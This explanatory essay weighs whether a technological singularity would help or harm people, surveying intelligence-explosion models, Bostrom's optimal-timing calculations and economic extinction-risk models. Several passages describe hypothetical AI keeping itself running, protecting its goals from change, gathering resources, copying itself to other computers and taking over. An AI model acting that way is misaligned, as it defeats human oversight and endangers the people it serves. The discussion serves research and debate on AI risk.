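# Would a technological singularity make people better off, and who should steer it?

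## What the singularity is and how its outcome can be judged

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) drives change faster than people can follow or control. The term dates from the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and the "essential singularity" it seemed to be approaching. Writers have since predicted outcomes ranging from the end of ageing to human extinction, and many doubt that a singularity will happen at all. They also disagree about whether it would make people better off, and about who should decide whether, when and how it happens. They disagree partly because they use the word for at least three different ideas.

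### Three versions of the idea

The oldest is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each faster than the last. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in a passage that Vinge (1993) later reprinted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be what writers now call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with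 the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was more interested in the limit of prediction. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". He reasoned that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running simulations in their heads. Minds that ran these simulations even faster would leave human forecasters as far behind as people have left the animals. Besides AI, Vinge listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain as possible routes to the singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

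The third version, accelerating change, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extrapolated from a long record of exponential growth. He calculated that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Growth would remain mathematically finite but look vertical to unenhanced humans. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology, so there would be no separate party to which they could lose control.

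Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, distinguished these three versions in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He pointed out that they support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curves to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will neither change the pace of progress, as Good expected, nor make the future unpredictable, as Vinge did. If Vinge's claim held in its strongest form, nobody could foresee anything about life after the singularity, including whether people would be better off. The definition above needs only a weaker form, in which change can outrun people's ability to control it but people can still reason about some of its effects, such as who owns the machines.

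### Whether the loop would run

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth that all of this requires. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that their intelligence would then accelerate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. Growth of that sort seldom lasts, so he puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who predicts an explosion. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at about 11 billion.

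Thorstad argues mainly that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014 chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and only vast increases in labour and money kept the doubling going. He thinks handing the work to machines would not help much, because ideas get harder to find whoever does the research. He also points to bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, and the smallest transistors are already about ten atoms across. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction.

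The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in intelligence over the average person led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the first years of the field, when easy discoveries remained, so it is no evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement.

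The best reply concedes that ideas get harder to find, but holds that progress can still accelerate if the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Whether it does is a matter of measurement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and that research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, the same computers can then run about 2.8 times as many artificial researchers, and the next round of progress is faster. If r is 0.7, they can run only about 1.6 times as many, and progress slows. The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become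 ten times faster within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The argument depends heavily on the condition "no other bottleneck", as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Training time could also be a bottleneck, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. Researchers also lack data on which tasks will resist automation. Even if the software loop is weak, Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* describes slower loops that could still matter, in which AI improves the design of chips and then their manufacture.

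Thorstad and his critics are also arguing about different amounts of growth. Thorstad argues against a rise sustained over several orders of magnitude, while Chan and colleagues describe years of progress squeezed into months for as long as r stays above 1. His arguments make it likely that any acceleration would end, but they don't establish how far it would go first. Even a few years of progress within months could be more than governments and labour markets can absorb.

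Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the condition for the loop to sustain itself without extra people or computers. It uses elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% rise in another. In the simplest version with AI researchers there are three:

- a, the effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which new improvements arrive;
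- b, the effect of better algorithms on AI capability;
- c, the effect of AI capability on the rate at which new improvements arrive.

Progress accelerates by itself when a + b × c is greater than 1. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless companies keep adding staff and chips. If c rises to 1.4 because AI has become a better researcher, the total is 1.1. On this account, an explosion follows from Good's machine only if the sum exceeds 1, whereas Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve very quickly at tuning algorithms but much more slowly at medicine or anything else that people would notice, which matters for welfare.

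By late 2026, AI does a large part of the work inside the companies that build it, by their own count. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, relay the main figures. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. These figures measure shares of work, and a company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase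 at roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though they consider the calculation tentative and think the increase per point is growing. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold has not been reached. Neither estimate supports the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project do appear to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, judging by the title of their November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

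### Putting a value on an uncertain outcome

If the event is possible but uncertain, its value depends on how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely each one is. Expected welfare is the sum of each outcome's value for those affected multiplied by its probability. Suppose that life now has a value of 100 for the present generation, and that a singularity has a 90% chance of raising that to 300 and a 10% chance of killing everyone, which counts as 0. Expected welfare is then 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 0, or 270, and the gamble looks excellent. If the better life is worth only 110, because comfortable people gain little from further riches, expected welfare falls to 99 and the gamble is a bad one, even though the chance of disaster is the same. Economists have built models to derive such values and the risk worth taking for them, and surveys supply the probabilities, but someone must first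 decide what the values measure.

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. On the first, hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter. On the second, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. On the third, the objective-list account, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The usual candidates are knowledge, friendship, achievement and control over one's own life.

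Vinge described a future that the three accounts of well-being would judge differently. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant "your every safe wish" and still have nearly all its time free. People would live among benevolent gods in a universe they never really understood. A hedonist should welcome this future, since nobody need be ill or bored. For someone who cares about satisfied preferences, the answer depends on which wishes are safe. Vinge remarked that one of his own wishes might be to become one of the gods, and that wish may go unsatisfied, as may the wish to earn a living by skilled work or to have a real vote on how society runs. Those wants could fade over a generation or two, and it is far from clear whether a population that has stopped wanting self-government has gained or lost. On the objective-list account, health and friendship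 would count in favour of this future, and the loss of understanding and achievement would count against it, but there is no agreed method for weighing these goods against each other.

### Whose welfare counts

The example with 300 units counted only people alive at the time. This is the right approach on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, usually those who already exist. Other philosophers give equal weight to people not yet born, which can reverse the result. Suppose there are a hundred generations, including the present one, and slower, safer progress would bring every later generation to 300 anyway. Waiting then yields 100 for the present generation and 29,700 for the other ninety-nine, or 29,800 in all. The gamble yields an expected total of 0.9 × 30,000, or 27,000, so waiting is better for humanity as a whole,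 even though the gamble is better for people alive now.

That reversal depends on there being a slower route to the better life. Without one, waiting leaves every generation at 100, for a total of 10,000, and the gamble is clearly better. Much of the debate over delaying AI is therefore about whether delay would lose the benefits or only postpone them.

The welfare of AI systems may count as well, if any of them can feel or want things, but nobody knows whether they can. Vinge imagined a future full of machines with roughly human abilities. Some would only process signals and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that a person like that in his own day would have been put in a mental hospital. He also recalled Good's rule that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. AI systems could also be numerous.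 Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert research at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support an AI workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers. If these workers had a welfare of their own, it might outweigh that of the people they served, so a future could be terrible overall even if it was pleasant for every human.

### Control over the outcome

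Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want or what is good for them. The choice between these two standards matters because when people want something harmful, a system that gives them what they ask for will act differently from one that does what is good for them.

An AI takeover is a state in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer reverse them. It need not kill anyone. In 1951, Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control, according to the timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012). Existential risk is a wider idea, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Judging whether that potential has been lost requires a theory of what it was for. A hedonist could regard a gentle and permanent takeover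 as a success, while someone who counts self-government as an objective good could regard it as an existential catastrophe.

Steering means deciding whether the transition happens, when, how fast, toward what ends and for whose benefit. Vinge thought that whether it happens was already settled, because automation brings such an advantage in war and trade that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He still believed that people could set the starting conditions, where a small change could have large effects, though he admitted that the right change might be hard to recognise.

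### What evidence can show about an event that has not happened

Technical knowledge alone does not settle these matters. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the disagreement between believers and sceptics to three only partly technical assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. Philosophical argument helps most with the first and third. It can expose a hidden premise or a contradiction, but it yields no probabilities. Researchers can use an economic model to work out what follows from a given growth rate and risk of extinction, but they must get both numbers from elsewhere.

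Surveys report the opinions of experts, whose record on this subject is poor. Good, for example, thought it more probable than not that his machine would exist before 2000. Experiments and field studies are much stronger evidence because they measure what happens to people who rely on AI, but those people use today's systems and can usually still switch them off. A proposal for a new institution shows that someone has thought through a way of deciding, but not that powerful companies or states would obey it. Polls show what the public wants, as do citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence before they give a view, but neither shows whether anyone can deliver it. The events of 2026 come closest to direct observation, because they show how companies and governments behave when AI becomes both dangerous and valuable but people can still pause it.

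## Philosophical arguments that it would help or harm people

### More intelligence, better lives

The optimistic argument starts from history. Smallpox killed people for thousands of years until doctors learned to vaccinate against it, and harvests grew once chemists learned to make fertiliser. In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Most past gains in health and wealth came from people using their intelligence to solve problems.
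2. Superintelligence would solve such problems far better and faster than people can.
3. Most of what still makes lives short or miserable is a problem of this kind.
4. People would get the benefit of the solutions.
5. So superintelligence would make people much better off.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the possible benefits in detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields. He predicted that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and people might live about twice as long.

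Amodei does not think intelligence alone would achieve this. Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, because cells grow and animals age at their own pace. Some data do not exist yet, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Clinical trials, laws and public distrust can delay a treatment long after its discovery. He is less confident about AI's benefits outside medicine. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to inherently favour democracy or peace, and thinks people would have to work for that outcome.

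The optimistic argument depends mostly on the claim that more intelligence can solve today's problems. This is plausible for Alzheimer's disease, which nobody knows how to cure. It is less plausible for tuberculosis, which still kills more than a million people a year even though antibiotics can cure it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, an unsigned draft chapter that has not yet been peer reviewed, similarly argues that poverty and climate change persist partly because many people would have to act against their own short-term interests to solve them. A solution would have to work, arrive in time, cost little enough and be morally acceptable to everyone involved, and perhaps no such solution exists. The optimistic argument is therefore much stronger for medicine than for politics.

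### Goals that leave people out

Pessimists usually accept that superintelligence could solve problems, but deny that people would benefit. The best-known version of their argument, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), rests on two theses.

According to the goal-independence thesis, which Bostrom calls orthogonality, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding the means to an end, so a system could be brilliant and have no final goal except making paperclips.

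According to the resource-seeking thesis, or instrumental convergence, almost any final goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, protect its goal from change, improve its abilities and gather resources. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove a theorem cannot prove it after someone switches the system off, and will probably finish sooner with more computers.

A superintelligence whose final goal left out human welfare would have reason to take the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and to stop anyone from interfering, even if it hated no one. It would also be clever enough to succeed.

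Neither thesis shows that this is likely. Goal-independence is only the claim that a brilliant system with a worthless goal is possible, and resource-seeking is a claim about what such a system would have reason to do. The argument depends mostly on a further premise, that companies will build systems with goals of this sort.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon also challenged the theses themselves in 2021, arguing that the pessimistic case uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. A system would need general intelligence to escape human control, which in people includes the ability to question their own goals, but it would need only skill at finding means to turn the world into paperclips. A system that can think about anything should be able to think about whether paperclips are worth having. The usual reply is that it could, and might conclude that they are. A confidence trickster can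 understand what a victim wants without caring about it. Similarly, understanding human values gives a system no reason to act on them, unless some moral truths motivate everyone who grasps them, and philosophers disagree about whether any do.

Amodei appeals to experience to dispute the resource-seeking argument. In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat stories turn out wrong. Olle Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody denies the complications. Haggstrom thinks that if Amodei's work has taught him that the dire predictions will fail in ways that favour humanity, he should explain to everyone how.

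One possible explanation is that trained systems will have many loosely held aims, or aims they can satisfy with few resources. Such a system would soon have no reason to gather more, just as most people want money but few want all of it. But companies want AI that persists with long and difficult tasks, and training for persistence may bring back some of the behaviour Bostrom described.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. It follows that people should work on control before the explosion starts. The weak point is the word "controlled", which suggests control by humanity as a whole. The people in control might be the board of one company or the head of one government, and they could align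 a superintelligence perfectly with their own wishes and leave everyone else worse off.

### Certain doom or ordinary technology

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers do not write an AI system's goals. They train a network until it behaves well in tests, and its goals may be quite different from the ones they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left descendants, yet people invented contraception. They believe a superintelligence made by present methods would almost certainly have goals that left no room for people, and would be able to achieve them. Nobody could learn from the first failure because it would kill everyone.

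They conclude that nations should ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

Few researchers deny that training can produce goals nobody intended. The controversial premises are that these goals would almost certainly be fatal and that there would be no second chance. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A system with immense resources and even a slight concern for people could keep them alive with very little effect on its other aims. Humanity would survive such a takeover, though people's lives might be miserable.

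The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the claim about second chances in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations change how they work, which can take decades. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign their buildings before they benefited much from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that people's power comes mostly from tools and institutions, and that people can keep power over AI through audits, restricted access and monitoring. A sensible organisation will let a system make major decisions only after it has handled minor ones well, so dangerous faults should appear while they are still easy to correct.

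This is a good reply to the idea that the first serious mistake must be the last, but it relies on organisations adopting AI slowly and keeping control of it. The companies that build AI, however, have handed much of their own work to it very quickly. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that acts where nobody has installed it, for example by copying itself to other computers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the benefits will also come slowly. The progress Amodei expects within a decade would take closer to a century, and there would be much less reason to expect either paradise or extinction.

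### How long to wait

If superintelligence could bring enormous gains or extinction, and safety research reduces the danger every year, people have to decide how long to wait before building it. Bostrom has given two very different answers because he considered the interests of different groups of people in each.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. It supposes that ten billion people could live around an average star and that our supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. Each second's delay in settling them therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a minute fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated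 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss, but the person-affecting view does not. Any decision that greatly changes the future also changes who meets whom and which children they have. As Bostrom explains, such a decision usually makes no particular future person better or worse off. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills people who exist. Speed therefore matters as well as safety, since people alive today will die of old age if the technology comes too late.

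In the 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how much speed matters to people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes. He puts their average remaining life at 40 years. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, people alive today gain years on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. They should therefore accept any risk below 97%.

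Waiting makes the choice more interesting, because each year of delay reduces the danger from AI but lets more people die of ordinary causes. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400 a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

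Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth every year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula then gives these results for people alive today:

| Wait before launch | Risk of extinction at launch | Share of people alive today who live to see it | Average remaining life of people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 1,120 years |
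| 8 months | 18.6% | 98% | 1,121 years |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 78% | 1,023 years |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 29% | 429 years |
| For ever | No launch | None | 40 years |

Waiting eight months is best for them, although it adds less than a year to their lives on average. Waiting fifty years would make the launch almost perfectly safe, but they would lose an average of nearly 700 years of life each, mainly because seven in ten would die before the launch.

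The answer is very different if future generations count at the rate given in *Astronomical Waste*. Waiting another year is then worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point. In this example, that remains true for about 160 years, assuming nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. If other dangers, such as war or engineered disease, carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, the best wait would be about 29 years. The risk from AI would by then be just under 1%. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore choose launch dates 28 years apart because one of them counts only people alive today.

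Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Binder therefore warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because such actors might launch a somewhat safer system when they would otherwise have waited.

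Even for people alive today, the best wait can depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give immediate launch as the best choice. Adding a discount rate of 3%, which reduces the weight of future welfare by 3% for each year that passes, makes the best wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. The best wait varies much less when safety improves quickly. If the same 50% risk halves every year, the best wait is between three and four years under all of these assumptions.

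Bostrom's more detailed models account for researchers probably learning fastest once they have the finished system to study. In these models, it is often best to build quickly, then pause for months or a few years before wide use, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that people's interests conflict because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

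### Whether a vast benefit can justify a large risk

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. But the argument can support taking a large risk even when a very long life is unlikely. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a successful launch would bring lives of 1,400 years, and that otherwise people would live for 40 more years. The average would then be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or 53.6 years, and people alive today should still accept a 25% risk of immediate death. Many readers will see this result as a reason to distrust the method.

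One objection to the conclusion is that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. He allows for this with a curve from health economics, on which a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. In the example with the 1% chance, the acceptable risk then falls from 25% to 11%. The same question arises about extra consumption in the economic models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner.

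Anyone who thinks that years beyond about seventy add little to a life would accept much less risk. Bostrom answers that people find long life unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value the months they have left, but hardly that anyone would value their tenth century of life as much as their fifth decade.

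*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* disputes the supposed benefits of superintelligence. Some enthusiasts want to build data centres faster, despite their demand for energy and water, in the hope that superintelligence will solve climate change. The chapter's main objection is that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their lives, and skill with language need not bring skill at science or diplomacy. A system with every ability at its maximum might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing time that its answers would come too late. A more limited system is easier to imagine, but it might lack the abilities that the problem requires.

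The chapter also suggests that the benefit and the danger come from the same freedom. To find solutions people have missed, a system must be free to set goals, gather information and make plans, but this would also let it choose goals that are bad for people. If that is right, developers may not be able to remove the risk and keep all of the benefit, even though a model with separate numbers for each can make this seem possible.

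These are good reasons to doubt promises about climate change, where a late solution may be useless. They are weaker reasons to doubt the hope of curing ageing, because a cure would be just as valuable in fifty years to the people alive then. Most of the chapter's evidence about AI's deficiencies comes from work published between 2019 and 2024, which is old for this field. Its conclusion that the risk is "simply unacceptable" also goes beyond its argument. The chapter shows that enthusiasts have not justified their confidence, but a benefit that nobody has shown to be likely may still have a 1% chance, and on Bostrom's method that can be enough to justify the gamble. Anyone who rejects the gamble must either argue that the chance is far smaller or reject the method.

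The method should probably be rejected, at least as a complete guide. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 people in every hundred would then pass the test if the other three lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40. Most people would call this an atrocity, yet its average is the same as that of a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds.

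The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses to have an operation and risks only one life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Haggstrom thinks requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive, but he would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people, if offered a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, would think the questioner had lost his mind. Bostrom answers a similar complaint, in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by saying that a patient also needs to know the odds. One can study how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it.

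Other readers there objected that, besides years of healthy life, people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. One reader added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is worth studying separately for that reason. So on his own account, eight months is the answer to only part of the question. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations will want to wait longer, because so many future people could exist.

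### What survival leaves open

In the arguments so far, success is mostly a single outcome in which people survive and the machines serve them. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this leaves out much of what matters. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he writes that the leaders of AI companies promise cures, wealth and good education, but that these fall far short of a complete picture of a good society. He argues that humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have had, for three main reasons. Humanity could survive in many kinds of future, and only some of them are close to the best it could achieve. Competition between companies and states gives little reason to expect one of those. Decisions made during the transition could set the course of the future indefinitely.

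Whether it is more valuable to prevent extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives depends partly on how good those futures would otherwise be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and that the average future in which it survives achieves 10% of the value of the best possible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while doubling the value of the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 16%. If those futures already achieved 90% of the best, the expected value would be 72%. Perfecting them would then raise it to 80%, while removing the risk of extinction would raise it to 90%.

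The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to come close to the best future. MacAskill points out that almost every utopia from Plato's onwards looks repellent to later readers, although each seemed obviously right to its author. He recommends aiming instead for "viatopia", a society that is not ideal but is well placed to reach something excellent. It would have material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe and many options still open. By "best feasible" he means an outcome so good that only one in ten thousand possible outcomes would be better, but people alive today might be delighted with far less. MacAskill himself mentions the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that, for most people, making sure that abundance arrives and that they get some of it matters much more than getting a larger share.

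But survival could also leave people worse off. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes how that might happen. Rulers have always needed other people to work and fight for them, which has limited what they could do. If machines did both, even a democracy could turn into an autocracy. A state with a temporary lead could also make it permanent by seizing resources in space, since the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A launch could therefore count as a complete success in Bostrom's calculation and still leave everyone living for 1,400 years under a government they could never remove.

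## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction

Bostrom measured the benefit of a successful launch mainly in years of life. Economists have built similar models in which success also makes people richer, and they ask how much danger that growth would justify. They imagine a planner who wants to maximize total welfare and can allow or forbid a risky technology. The planner adds up welfare in each future year, with and without the technology, giving later years less weight according to the discount rate, ρ, and counting extinction as zero welfare.

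Let W₀ be the total without the technology and W₁ the total with it if all goes well. By the reasoning Bostrom used for a launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is

x* = 1 − W₀/W₁

If success would raise total welfare by a quarter, for example, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 20%. Economists who use this method have calculated limits ranging from less than one in a hundred thousand to anything short of certain extinction. The limits vary so widely mainly because they depend on how much extra consumption adds to welfare.

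### How fast riches lose their value

The usual formula for the link between consumption and welfare is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here C is a person's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and u(C) is the welfare, or utility, it brings. The risk aversion coefficient, θ, determines how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. If θ is 0, each extra unit of consumption adds the same utility.

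At θ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of C, which the formula approaches as θ gets close to 1. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same 0.69 units of utility for a poor family as for a billionaire, so utility has no upper limit as consumption grows.

At θ = 2 the formula becomes 1 − 1/C. Someone with twice the minimum has a utility of 0.5, someone with ten times the minimum has 0.9, and someone with a hundred times has 0.99. Each doubling of C now only halves the remaining distance to 1, so utility never reaches 1. For any θ above 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1).

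When utility has a ceiling, growth can add only a limited amount to it, but extinction would still eliminate all of it. For people who already have 90% of the maximum utility, even unlimited wealth would justify an extinction risk of no more than 10%.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try values of θ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, because most estimates based on people's choices about work, saving and risk are above 1. Those choices were made at ordinary incomes. Nobody has observed how much better life becomes when consumption rises fifty-fold, so the ceiling is an extrapolation.

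### Ten per cent growth at a one per cent risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and asks how long a society should use it. The 10% is a generous assumption, since American living standards have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and Jones describes the 1% as "completely made up".

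To compare the two, he needs to express the value of life in terms of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so the society should go ahead.

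As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume in it. The planner should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from another year of danger then equals the gain from growth. With log utility (θ = 1), this ratio starts at 6 and rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving all 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

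With θ = 2, the value of a year is 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

| θ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk of extinction is 2%, that is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the first day, and the society should not use the AI at all, even with log utility. These risk figures are invented, and lowering the risk by one percentage point, to 1%, would mean the society should use the AI for forty years.

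Rich and poor people should also disagree. At θ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, an American who consumes twice as much as average should refuse at once, because they value a year of life at 13 times their own yearly consumption. An American who consumes half as much as average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and should want to continue for more than eleven years.

### Infinite consumption and longer lives

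In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk that everyone dies as soon as society adopts the AI. If people survive, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when θ is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3.

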